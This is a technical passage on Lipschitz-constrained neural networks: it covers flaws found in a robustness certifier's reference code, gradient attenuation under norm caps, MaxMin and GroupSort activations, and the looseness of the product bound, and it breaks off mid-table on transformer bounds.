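A program that evaluates a correct formula can still contain errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs that code meets its specification, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. While developing it, they found three flaws in the reference code for GloRo Nets, which are classifiers by Leino and colleagues that can abstain.

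One flaw was in the power iteration, which divides a vector by its length in every round. The code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This makes no difference for ordinary weights, but if a layer's only weight is 10⁻⁵, one round multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰, and the added constant is ten times the vector's length. The program then estimated the norm at 9.43 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵.

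Tobler and colleagues used this to build a model that falsely appeared robust. They trained a network on the MNIST handwritten digits without any robust training, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves both the network's answers and the true product bound essentially unchanged, but the certifier's estimate of the bound fell sharply, and it reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, 8,682 were certified as robust but were successfully attacked within that radius, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

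The second flaw was in how the code handled ties. To calculate the score for abstaining, the code should exclude only the winning class, but it excluded every class whose score equaled the winner's. If all the scores are equal, no rival class remains, and the certifier accepts the answer at any radius even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs by searching for images that make every score zero.

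The third flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with limited range and precision. For weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest that 32-bit numbers represent at full precision, the program computed a Lipschitz bound of zero, which certifies every prediction as robust to any change in the input.

All three demonstrations used specially prepared models or inputs, so they do not show that published GloRo results are badly wrong. Tobler and colleagues also trained networks normally and compared their verified certifier with the original code. The accuracy figures are percentages of test images. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

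| Dataset | Radius | Certified robust accuracy, original code | Certified robust accuracy, verified | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.41 | 95.40 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.57 | 79.54 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.17 | 35.95 | 19 hours |

Verification therefore barely reduced certified accuracy. It did take computing time, although certifying an answer takes about 8 milliseconds once the bounds are ready. It also restricted the choice of networks, since the certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. This restriction helps to explain the low figure on CIFAR-10, where convolutional networks do much better.

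The computation is slow because the certifier uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and it ran on a laptop in these tests. It runs Gram iteration, truncates the entries to 16 decimal places to keep the fractions manageable, and adds a proven bound on the truncation error. Some of the 19 hours look avoidable, because the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and 512 outputs, and the certifier repeatedly multiplies 3,072 × 3,072 matrices. Starting from the transposed matrix would give the same norm using 512 × 512 matrices, with about 216 times fewer multiplications per round after the first.

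Even the verified version has a gap, because its proof assumes exact real-number arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its results at every step. The difference is usually tiny with 32-bit numbers but matters more at low precision. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about the orthogonal networks that Hu and colleagues train in reduced precision. Rounding a number to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%. If rounding the weights raised the norm of each of 40 layers from 1 to 1.004, the product would be 1.17, and a certificate that assumed a bound of 1 would be 17% too large.

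### Before reporting a certificate

None of this requires exact norms during training. One round of power iteration per step is fine for guiding the optimizer, provided that a separate calculation at the end treats the trained network as if nothing were known about its norms. That calculation should go as follows:

1. Fix the weights in the form and precision that the deployed network will use.
2. Compute an upper bound on the norm of every linear layer, with its actual padding and stride, using Gram iteration or another method that errs upward. Round upward as well.
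3. Combine these bounds with those for activations, skip connections and normalization layers. Use the result even if it is slightly above the intended limit, or shrink the weights and compute it again.
4. Certify an answer only if its margin is strictly larger than √2·L·ε, where L is the bound and ε the radius. A tie must fail.
5. Leave room for rounding in the scores. If each score can be wrong by up to δ, the margin can be wrong by 2δ on the original image and by another 2δ on the changed one, so the margin has to exceed √2·L·ε + 4δ.
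6. Attack the certified answers within their radii. A single success proves that something is wrong.

Another useful check is to halve one layer's weights and double the next layer's in a bias-free ReLU network, then recompute the certificates. They should not change by more than rounding error. Repeating this test would have exposed the flaw behind the 98.42% figure without any attack.

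## Why do gradients shrink as they pass through capped layers?

A network can satisfy its norm limits exactly and still be hard to train, because a capped layer limits the gradient on its way back as well as the signal on its way forward. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and works back towards the input. Suppose a linear layer computes y = Wx + b, and g is the gradient with respect to y. A small change dx in the layer's input changes the loss by gᵀW·dx, so the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so

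‖Wᵀg‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖g‖.

If the norm of W is at most 1, the gradient either keeps its length or gets shorter as it passes through the layer. The same is true of ReLU, which multiplies each entry by 0 or 1. No later step can restore the lost length, so the reductions accumulate from layer to layer. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* calls this gradient norm attenuation. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) points out that layers close to the input then receive small gradients, which makes training slow and difficult.

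The inequality also usefully stops gradients from growing out of control. *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (2020) proves an upper bound of this kind for networks used to train image generators.

### How much does a typical gradient shrink?

Under the inequality, a gradient can keep its full length only in directions whose singular value is 1. If W is square and the gradient g points in a random direction, the average of ‖Wᵀg‖² is ‖g‖² times the mean of the squared singular values. The layer therefore typically multiplies the gradient's length by the square root of that mean, the root-mean-square singular value.

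In a large n × n matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the largest singular value is about twice the root-mean-square singular value. The squares of the n singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, which is about n², so their mean is about n and the root-mean-square singular value is about √n. The largest singular value is about 2√n by the Bai–Yin law, which *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) states for matrices of any shape. For n = 1,000, the two values are about 31.6 and 63.2.

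Spectral normalization divides the matrix by its largest singular value, which leaves a root-mean-square singular value of 1/2. A typical gradient therefore halves at each layer, and after ten layers it has about 0.001 of its original length. The scale of the initial random weights makes no difference, because the division cancels it.

ReLU shortens the gradient further. With random weights, about half the units in a layer are inactive, and each of these sets one entry of the gradient to zero. That halves the squared length, which multiplies the length by √½, or about 0.71. The matrix and ReLU together multiply the length by about 0.35 per layer, or about 0.00003 over ten layers.

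Changing the layer widths doesn't solve the problem. For a layer with N outputs and n inputs, the largest singular value is about √N + √n by the Bai–Yin law. After normalization, the layer multiplies the length of a typical gradient by √n/(√N + √n) on the backward pass and the length of a typical signal by √N/(√N + √n) on the forward pass. These two factors add up to 1. A layer with four times as many outputs as inputs preserves two thirds of the signal's length but one third of the gradient's.

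The shrinking signal also affects the weight gradients. The gradient with respect to a weight matrix is g·xᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output. In a chain of square layers without biases, x is smallest near the output of the network and g is smallest near the input. These effects cancel, so all the weight matrices receive gradients of about the same tiny size. Adam can compensate for much of this by rescaling the gradients, but it doesn't change the initial network, whose scores barely respond to the input. That network's margins are tiny, and so are its certified radii, because the certificate is still calculated with a bound of 1.

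### Dividing a convolution by the wrong norm can help

For convolutions, the shrinkage depends on which norm the program divides by. A 3×3 convolution with c input channels, c output channels and random weights of variance 1 has a typical gradient factor of √(9c) = 3√c before normalization, because each output combines nine weights per input channel. At each frequency of the Fourier transform, those nine weights combine into one entry of a c × c matrix. The entries are about three times as large as the individual weights, so the convolution's norm is about 6√c. The flattened kernel has c rows and 9c columns, so its norm is only about √c + √(9c) = 4√c.

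Dividing by the true norm halves the gradient's length at each layer, as in a dense layer. Dividing by the flattened norm leaves 3/4 of it. After ten layers without ReLU, the gradient keeps 0.001 of its length in the first case and 0.056 in the second. Using the flattened norm by mistake therefore makes a network easier to train, although it invalidates a certificate.

*Sparsity Aware Normalization for GANs* (Kligvasser and Michaeli, 2021) reports an example from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains an image generator against a critic, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Kligvasser and Michaeli trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 twice from the same initial weights. Training worked well when they divided each layer of the critic by the flattened norm, but it failed completely when they divided by the true norm, which they attribute to extremely small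 weights and vanishing gradients. In a trained critic, the flattened norm was typically about a quarter of the true one, so layers normalized by it could still stretch their inputs about fourfold. This stretching may be one reason spectral normalization has a reputation for preventing vanishing gradients in GANs.

These factors all describe networks with random weights, before training. An orthogonal matrix already has an operator norm of 1, so spectral normalization doesn't change it, and its typical factor is 1. A capped network that is initialized with orthogonal matrices avoids the initial shrinkage in its linear layers, but not in its ReLUs.

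### Activations that preserve the gradient

A layer has gradient norm preservation if it leaves the length of the backpropagated gradient unchanged, meaning that its Jacobian J satisfies ‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖ for every gradient g. A square linear layer has this property exactly when its matrix is orthogonal. A layer with more outputs than inputs can't have it for every g, because Jᵀ maps some nonzero gradients to zero, but it can still preserve the norms of the gradients that actually occur.

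ReLU can shorten the gradient because it sets some entries to zero. The absolute value preserves the gradient's length, since its slope is always −1 or 1. So does MaxMin, an activation that groups units in pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). For example, MaxMin turns (2, 5) into (5, 2). If the gradient arriving from above is (3, 4), the 3 belongs to the 5 and the 4 to the 2, so MaxMin passes back (4, 3), which still has length 5. With the input (2, −5) and the same gradient, ReLU would pass back (3, 0), which has length 3.

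MaxMin is a special case of GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues introduced for norm-limited networks. GroupSort divides the units into groups of a chosen size and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of both signal and gradient. The network remains nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

Another way to understand MaxMin is as a fold. Let s = (a + b)/√2 and t = (a − b)/√2, which are the coordinates of (a, b) after an orthogonal change of axes. Then

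max(a, b) = (s + |t|)/√2

min(a, b) = (s − |t|)/√2.

MaxMin therefore changes the axes, takes the absolute value of one coordinate and changes the axes back. This folds the plane along the line a = b without stretching or shrinking it anywhere. The Householder activations of Singla and colleagues generalize this by learning the fold line.

### What a slope of one requires

The absolute value function |x| shows why the choice of activation matters. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and ReLU networks usually compute it as

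|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first matrix has entries 1 and −1, and the second has entries 1 and 1. Each has norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Dividing both matrices by √2 satisfies the cap, but the network then outputs |x|/2 instead of |x|. With MaxMin, the network can output |x| under the same cap. A first layer with norm 1 turns x into (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final row (1, −1)/√2 gives |x|.

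Anil and colleagues proved that a network with a single output must be linear if its weight matrices have operator norms of at most 1 and the gradient of its output with respect to its input has length 1 almost everywhere. The theorem applies when the activations act on each unit separately, have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and are monotonic, meaning that they never switch between rising and falling. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all meet these conditions, so a nonlinear network that uses them with capped weights must have gradients shorter than 1 on part of its input space.

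The proof works backwards from the output. Let the last layer be a row of weights wᵢ, and let dᵢ be the slope of the activation in unit i, which is between 0 and 1 for a rising activation. After passing back through this activation, the gradient has entries dᵢwᵢ. The remaining layers can't lengthen it, so it must already have length 1:

Σ dᵢ²·wᵢ² = 1, while Σ wᵢ² ≤ 1.

Both can hold only if dᵢ = 1 for every unit with a nonzero weight. The activations of these units therefore have slope 1 almost everywhere and at most add a constant. Removing them and multiplying the last two matrices gives a network with one fewer layer that satisfies the same conditions. Repeating this leaves a single linear layer. Since |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and is not linear, no capped ReLU network can compute it.

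The theorem concerns exact slopes of 1 and doesn't determine how close a deep ReLU network can come. With one hidden layer, the limit is easy to calculate. Let the input weights be aᵢ and the output weights bᵢ. Each ReLU is active either at the far left of the number line or at the far right, so the sizes of the two end slopes add up to at most

Σ |aᵢbᵢ| ≤ ‖a‖·‖b‖ ≤ 1.

If the slopes are equal and opposite, as in |x|, neither can exceed 1/2. The same inequality rules out even the identity function on the whole number line, as Kligvasser and Michaeli note. With a bias, the network can represent the identity on a limited range. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x + 1) − 1 equals x, because the ReLU's input is never negative. But the unit is then linear on that range, so the network gains slope by giving up nonlinearity there.

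Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had already found the same obstacle when distance is measured by the largest change in any single coordinate. They proved that any ReLU network that computes |x| has a product bound of at least 2 in that measure. Their proof adds the total change in a function's slope to the sizes of its slopes at both ends, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. ReLU can't increase this total, and a network with product bound k can reach at most 2k. A sine wave also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the total change in its slope is infinite, so no network with a finite product bound can approximate it closely along the whole line.

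### Can a unit-slope network do without smaller singular values?

Anil and colleagues also considered networks with any activation whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. They proved that each weight matrix in such a network can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function. The gradient must keep its full length through every layer, so it can pass only through directions whose singular value is 1. The other directions carry no gradient, and a small change to their singular values leaves the output unchanged. They conclude that raising these values all the way to 1 also leaves the output unchanged.

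This last step can fail, because a large change can activate parts of the network that previously had no effect. Suppose the first matrix is diag(1, 0), and the later layers compute max(|z₁|, |z₂|) from its outputs, which capped layers with MaxMin can do. The network then computes |x₁|. Raising the zero to 1 changes the function to max(|x₁|, |x₂|). In this example, changing the later matrices as well can recover |x₁|.

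Widening the network is a more general way to get singular values of 1. A single weight of 0.6 can become the row (0.6, 0.8), applied to the pair (x, 0). The output is still 0.6x, but the row has length 1. The same works for a whole matrix W if we add columns S with SSᵀ = I − WWᵀ and feed them zeros. The first layer can supply these zeros, and later layers can pass them on. This works for any capped network whose activations leave zeros at zero, whatever its gradient. A wide enough network of orthogonal layers can therefore compute any function that such a network computes with singular values below 1.

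The construction also shows that orthogonal matrices don't guarantee a strong gradient at the input. Part of the gradient flows to channels that are always zero, where it has no effect. The gradient's strength at the input therefore depends on whether the network uses the matrices' directions, as well as on their singular values.

### MaxMin has limits too

A network must preserve the gradient to reach a slope of 1, but that isn't enough to let it compute every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any such function with one output on a bounded region, but their proof limits the sum of the absolute weights in each row of the weight matrices after the first layer, not the operator norm. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) shows that, under the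 same limits, these networks can exactly represent any such function made of finitely many linear pieces.

Anil and colleagues left the question open for operator norms, and the answer for exact representation is no. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert (2023) proved that no capped MaxMin network can compute a zigzag that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −1/2 and 1/2, and then rises again. They therefore proposed an activation with this shape and learned turning points. Capped networks that use it can represent every function of one variable with finitely many linear pieces and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

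Later work also builds on sorting. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that one class of residual networks with GroupSort can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) uses MaxMin, under the name GroupSort2, with explicit norm limits on every layer.

### Does the shrinkage matter in practice?

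Estimating the Wasserstein distance is a clean test of these ideas. The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the least average distance you must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It also equals the largest possible difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, over all functions f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The best f has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so a network that loses slope underestimates the distance, and higher estimates are better.

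Anil and colleagues trained GANs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, froze the generators, and used three-layer dense networks, 720 units wide, to estimate the distance between real and generated images. Some networks used spectral normalization, and others used Björck's algorithm to make their weight matrices orthogonal. The factor in the table is typical for a square layer with random weights, as derived above.

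| Linear layers | Activation | Factor per layer | MNIST estimate | CIFAR-10 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | ReLU | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Spectral normalization | MaxMin | 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Björck | ReLU | 0.71 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Björck | MaxMin | 1 | 2.16 | 2.08 |

On MNIST, orthogonal matrices alone raised the estimate by 47%, MaxMin alone by 43%, and the two together more than doubled it. Sorting in groups of nine with Björck's algorithm gave slightly higher estimates, 2.31 on MNIST and 2.23 on CIFAR-10. The random-weight factors predict the best and worst combinations but not the order of the middle two on CIFAR-10. Some mismatch is expected because training changes the weights.

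Convolutional networks showed the same pattern in 2019, when *Preventing Gradient Attenuation* estimated the distance between real and generated STL-10 images. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised the estimate from 7.06 to 7.39 in networks that capped the true norm of each convolution, and from 8.28 to 9.91 in networks with orthogonal convolutions. MaxMin helped much more when the linear layers also preserved the gradient.

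The true distance is unknown in these experiments, so Anil and colleagues also constructed a problem with a known answer. One distribution is concentrated at the center of a sphere of radius 1, and the other is spread evenly over its surface, so the distance between them is 1. The best function is a cone with slope 1 in every direction. In an appendix, they compared spectral normalization with Björck's algorithm on this problem, using three hidden layers of 512 units and tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Björck's algorithm gave better estimates in fewer steps, and its advantage grew with the number of dimensions. They add that spectral normalization allows all the singular values to be 1, but that this rarely happens in practice.

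They used the same problem to compare activations. In 128 dimensions, ReLU networks reached 0.51 at depth 3 and 0.60 at depth 7, while MaxMin networks reached 0.87 and 0.95 at those depths. In 512 dimensions at depth 7, ReLU reached 0.49 and MaxMin 0.88. Networks that sorted each whole layer reached 1.00 in every case, even at depth 3.

Few practical tasks need a slope of 1 everywhere, so Anil and colleagues looked for signs of the same conflict in MNIST classifiers with orthogonal matrices. In an ordinary ReLU network, almost no units were active on more than 40% of the training images. As they lowered the network's Lipschitz constant, more units stayed active, and in the worst case about 10% were active on every image. Those units passed the full gradient back but did no nonlinear processing. Anil and colleagues say the effect on what the network can represent is unclear.

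They also measured the singular values of the whole network's Jacobian for classifiers with a Lipschitz limit of 10. The values were spread between about 4 and 8 with ReLU but were between 9 and 10 with GroupSort, so the GroupSort network's slope was close to the limit in all the measured directions.

### A cap does not require shrinkage

A cap of 1 allows every singular value to be 1, so the cap itself doesn't force gradients to shrink. If larger margins reduce the loss, training tends to raise the singular values that contribute to those margins. In the earlier example with diag(2, 0.5), the gradient of spectral normalization increased the smaller value.

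The best evidence for this reply is that AOL layers are nearly orthogonal after training. In a second architecture that Prach and Lampert examined, some columns still clearly overlapped, but far fewer than after ordinary training. Their loss also rewards large outputs. It keeps the gradient close to full size until an image has a margin of about 1/2 and encourages certified radii of up to 1.

But these networks also started with orthogonal weight matrices, so training never had to recover from shrunken gradients. If each of the main network's 28 layers had halved the gradient, it would have reached the input at about four billionths of its original length.

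Training can also move a capped layer away from orthogonality. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation* plotted the singular values of a convolution whose true norm was capped, before and after training a classifier, and found that training had pushed many of them to zero. When the method clipped the singular values instead of rescaling the whole kernel, most started near 0.5 and some rose towards 1. The paper attributes the difference to the rescaling, which is not the nearest-point projection in the Frobenius norm. The loss may also have contributed, because the classifiers used a hinge loss, which stops decreasing once the margin reaches a set value.

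The AOL result and this one differ in their initialization, loss, architecture and method of rescaling, so comparing them doesn't show which of these determines the final singular values. Some small singular values may even be useful, since differences that are irrelevant to the class shouldn't affect a classifier's output. But small departures from orthogonality compound in deep networks. If each layer typically multiplies the gradient's length by 0.9, the gradient keeps 35% of its length after ten layers but only 0.5% after fifty.

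## Why is the product bound loose for capped layers?

The product bound is exact only if every layer stretches the same signal by its largest factor, which requires each layer to output the signal in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Otherwise the network's true Lipschitz constant is below the bound. The ratio of the bound to the true constant is called the slack.

A layer with the matrix diag(1, 0.1) and a layer with diag(0.1, 1) both have an operator norm of 1, so the product bound for the two in sequence is 1. The first layer leaves the input (1, 0) unchanged, and the second shrinks it to (0.1, 0). The first layer shrinks the input (0, 1) to (0, 0.1), which the second leaves unchanged. Together the layers multiply every input by 0.1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.1 and the bound is 10 times too large. Five such pairs in a row have a constant of 0.00001, while the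 bound is still 1.

The slack in the first example comes from misalignment between the directions that the two layers scale by the largest factor. Small singular values alone don't cause slack. If both layers have the matrix diag(1, 0.1), their product is diag(1, 0.01), whose norm is exactly 1.

### When do two capped layers reach the bound?

Bhaskara, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *GraN-GAN* that two linear layers, each with a norm of 1, reach the product bound of 1 exactly when some vector keeps its full length through both. Spectral normalization usually leaves each layer with only one singular value at 1, so each layer preserves length along only one line. To reach the bound, the first layer's output along its line must fall on the second layer's line. Two random lines in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, and spectral normalization does not directly align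 them, although training might.

A network can avoid this alignment problem even if neither of the two layers has all its singular values equal to 1, although Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that one of them must. If 600 of the 1,000 singular values are 1 in both layers, the two sets of full-length directions overlap in at least 600 + 600 − 1,000 = 200 dimensions, however the layers are oriented. More generally, suppose each of m square layers of width n has at most k singular values below 1. Each layer can then remove at most k dimensions from the set of signals that have kept their full length, so at least n − mk dimensions remain. With ten layers of width 1,000, up to 99 smaller singular values per layer don't loosen the bound.

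One argument for clipping over rescaling is that clipping can leave many singular values exactly at the cap, while dividing the whole matrix by its norm usually leaves only one there.

### Ten random layers

How much slack should we expect if nothing aligns the layers? For large random matrices there is an exact answer. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, study products of m independent square matrices whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. (These are called Ginibre matrices. Penson and Życzkowski define them with complex entries, but real entries lead to the same limit.) As the matrices grow, the squared singular values of the product follow the Fuss–Catalan distribution. If the entries have variance 1/n, where n is the width, this distribution ends at

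(m + 1)^(m+1) / m^m.

For large matrices, this upper edge gives the largest squared singular value, as *Generating random density matrices* (2010) notes. With m = 1 the edge is 4, so a single matrix has a norm of 2, in agreement with the Bai–Yin law. Spectral normalization therefore divides each matrix by 2, and the norm of the normalized product is

√((m + 1)^(m+1) / m^m) / 2^m.

For ten layers, this is √(11¹¹/10¹⁰)/2¹⁰ = 5.34/1,024, or about 0.005, while the product bound is 1. The table compares this most-stretched direction with a typical direction, which each layer shortens by half.

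| Layers | Factor in a typical direction | Factor in the most-stretched direction | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0052 | about 190 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000071 | about 140,000 |

Even the most-stretched direction keeps little more of its length than a typical one. An input along the first layer's top direction keeps its full length through that layer, but it enters the second layer in an effectively random direction. The other nine layers each halve its length, leaving 0.002 of the original. The input that keeps the most length overall is a compromise among the top directions of all ten layers, and it keeps 0.005.

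The expression under the square root equals (m + 1)(1 + 1/m)^m, which is less than e(m + 1). The advantage of the most-stretched direction over a typical one therefore grows only about as fast as the square root of the depth, while the typical factor halves with every layer. *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) derives the corresponding limit for very long products, which implies that the average shrinkage per layer tends to one half even in the most-stretched direction.

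The calculation assumes wide square layers, independent weights and no activations, so it describes the linear part of a network at initialization. Training makes the layers depend on each other and could align the directions they amplify most or leave them as they are, so how loose the bound is for a trained network has to be measured.

### Units that switch off

Activations also make the bound loose, because a ReLU network can reach it only if the units that carry the most-stretched signal are all active at once.

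Suppose the first layer turns a number x into (x, −x)/√2 and the last layer turns its two inputs a and b into (a − b)/√2. Both matrices have norm 1, so the product bound is 1. Without an activation between them, the output is x, so the layers are perfectly aligned and the bound is exact. With a ReLU between them, only one of the two units is active at a time and the output is x/2, so the ReLU alone makes the bound too large by a factor of 2.

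But a ReLU can also make misaligned layers more sensitive. If the last layer computes (a + b)/√2 instead, the ReLU network outputs |x|/2, as in the earlier example. Without the ReLU, the two terms would always cancel. So the figure of 0.005 for ten random layers is not an upper limit when the layers have ReLUs.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how much an activation can increase the overlap between one layer's top output direction u and the next layer's top input direction v. If u and v are random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space, their overlap Σ uᵢvᵢ is close to zero because positive and negative terms cancel. If the activation switches off exactly the units with negative terms, the sum approaches 1/π, or about 0.32. No choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a larger overlap. If each layer's largest singular value is also far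 above the others, every activation layer contributes a factor of at least about π to the slack. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the slack is at least about π⁴, or 97.

The factor of π per layer depends on the assumption about the largest singular value. When the other singular values are close to the largest, a layer scales a signal outside the top direction almost as much as one along it. With random directions, this kind of misalignment can therefore be expected to loosen the bound by at most this factor.

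The bound can also be loose because no input reaches the region where a layer is steepest. Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, points out that the bound is exact only if the earlier layers map some pair of inputs to the points between which the next layer is steepest. In a ReLU network, some input must therefore produce the required combination of active units.

### What do orthogonal layers and MaxMin change?

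An orthogonal layer stretches every direction equally, so its alignment with neighboring layers doesn't matter. The product of square orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its norm is exactly 1. MaxMin acts as a permutation at almost every input, and permutations are orthogonal too. A network of square orthogonal layers with MaxMin between them therefore preserves the length of small changes to almost every input, which makes its product bound of 1 exact.

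The equal widths are essential. If one layer turns x into (x, 0) and the next keeps only the second entry, each layer's only singular value is 1, but the output is always zero. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) states that combining a layer whose matrix has orthonormal columns with one whose matrix has orthonormal rows generally doesn't give an orthogonal map. This problem arises when a network widens and later narrows, as many image classifiers do when they expand three color channels into dozens and finally reduce everything to a few scores. The product bound can therefore be somewhat loose in practice even when the layers are orthogonal.

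The certified radius can be too small even when the bound equals the true Lipschitz constant, because the margin depends only on the difference between two scores. For example, a change of length d in the input might move a pair of scores by up to d in the direction (1, 1), which raises both equally, but by only 0.2d in the direction (1, −1), which changes the margin. The Lipschitz constant is then 1, and the bound may also be exactly 1, but the certified radius is only a fifth of what it could be. Orthogonal layers prevent this if the network doesn't widen and then narrow between them and the final matrix has orthonormal rows, because every score difference then has the maximum slope of √2.

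The certificate can be inexact even when the network has the maximum slope everywhere. For example, a network of one orthogonal layer, MaxMin and a bias can compute the two scores (|x| + 0.1)/√2 and −(|x| + 0.1)/√2. At x = 1 the certified radius is 1.1, but the predicted class is the same for every input. The radius is the distance at which the margin would reach zero if it kept falling at the maximum rate. The margin does fall at that rate from x = 1 to x = 0, but then it rises again.

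### How much slack do trained networks have?

Measuring how loose the bound is requires the true Lipschitz constant, which Scaman and Virmaux proved is NP-hard to compute even for a ReLU network with two linear layers. They therefore trained small networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, for which a fine grid of inputs gives a very good approximation of the constant. The networks learned a smooth random function, with no limit on their layers' norms.

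They also proposed a tighter upper bound, SeqLip, which takes the alignment of neighboring layers into account. A ReLU network is linear wherever its set of active units stays the same, and its matrix there is

M_K·D_{K−1}⋯D₂·M₂·D₁·M₁,

where the M's are the weight matrices and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every other. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that this product has anywhere. SeqLip splits the product into one factor per activation layer. Each factor contains the output directions of the matrix before the activation, the input directions of the matrix after it, and the singular values of both. (A matrix between two activation layers contributes the square roots of its singular values to both factors.) SeqLip then finds the pattern of active units that makes each factor as large as possible, and multiplies the results. With 20 units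 per layer, a program can check all of the roughly one million patterns.

The table gives their 2018 results. The slack is the product bound divided by the constant from the grid search.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

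The true constant hardly changed between four and seven layers, while the bound grew ninefold. At ten layers, SeqLip removed a factor of about 8 from the bound and left a factor of 144. Misalignment between neighboring layers therefore accounts for only part of the slack, at least as SeqLip measures it. SeqLip treats each activation layer separately, so it allows combinations of active units that never occur together, and the best direction can differ from one factor to the next.

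These networks had no caps, but rescaling them to meet a cap would leave the bound equally loose. Dividing each weight matrix of a ReLU network by its norm, and adjusting the biases to match, lowers the bound and the true constant by the same factor. The ten-layer network would then have a bound of 1 and a true constant of about 0.0009. Training under a cap could, however, have led to different weights.

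For larger networks, the range of possible values for the slack is much wider. A ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST had a product bound of 4.5 million, which SeqLip reduced to 820,000. The steepest slope Scaman and Virmaux found by random search was 108, so the product bound was loose by a factor of at most about 42,000 and probably at least 5. They suspect that the search missed steeper places, as it had on the small networks. The figure of 820,000 is also approximate, because for large layers they used only the top 200 singular values and searched for the best pattern by gradient ascent. This version of SeqLip is therefore useful for estimating slack but unsafe for issuing certificates.

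Tanaka measured the sensitivity of a GAN critic for CIFAR-10 whose layers were capped by spectral normalization, with a nominal product bound of 1. Tanaka drew 500 pairs of generated images, divided the difference in the critic's output by the distance between the images, and took the largest ratio. It stayed around 0.08 during training, which would make the slack about 12. The true slack could be smaller, because random pairs are usually far apart and the ratio averages over steep and flat stretches between them. It could also be larger if the critic used the flattened norms of its convolutions, as early versions of spectral normalization did, because its real product bound would then exceed 1.

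Skip connections also loosen the bound. Bhaskara and colleagues report that a common spectrally normalized critic with skip connections has a bound of 1,024, even though every layer has a norm of 1.

Activations alone seem to loosen the bound much less in shallow networks. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weight matrices and a Lipschitz limit of 10. The ReLU network's steepest slope was about 8, so the bound was loose by a factor of at most 1.25. The GroupSort network came closer to 10 with the same kind of matrices, so the ReLU activation explains most of the gap between 8 and 10.

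### How large do the bounds of transformers become?

Newhouse and colleagues produced the most extreme bounds in 2025, when they limited the weight norms of transformers throughout training. Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so they removed layer normalization, replaced each skip connection with a weighted average, and divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of √d. With these changes, attention has a finite constant as long as its inputs are bounded.

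A three-layer transformer with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, had a bound below 2 and predicted the next character with 60% accuracy. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published six-layer baseline, though the baseline used a different optimizer and may not have been well tuned.

The results were very different for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The table shows the limit on each weight norm, the resulting bound on the whole network, the accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

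| Norm limit | Method | Bound on the network | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| 1 | Spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
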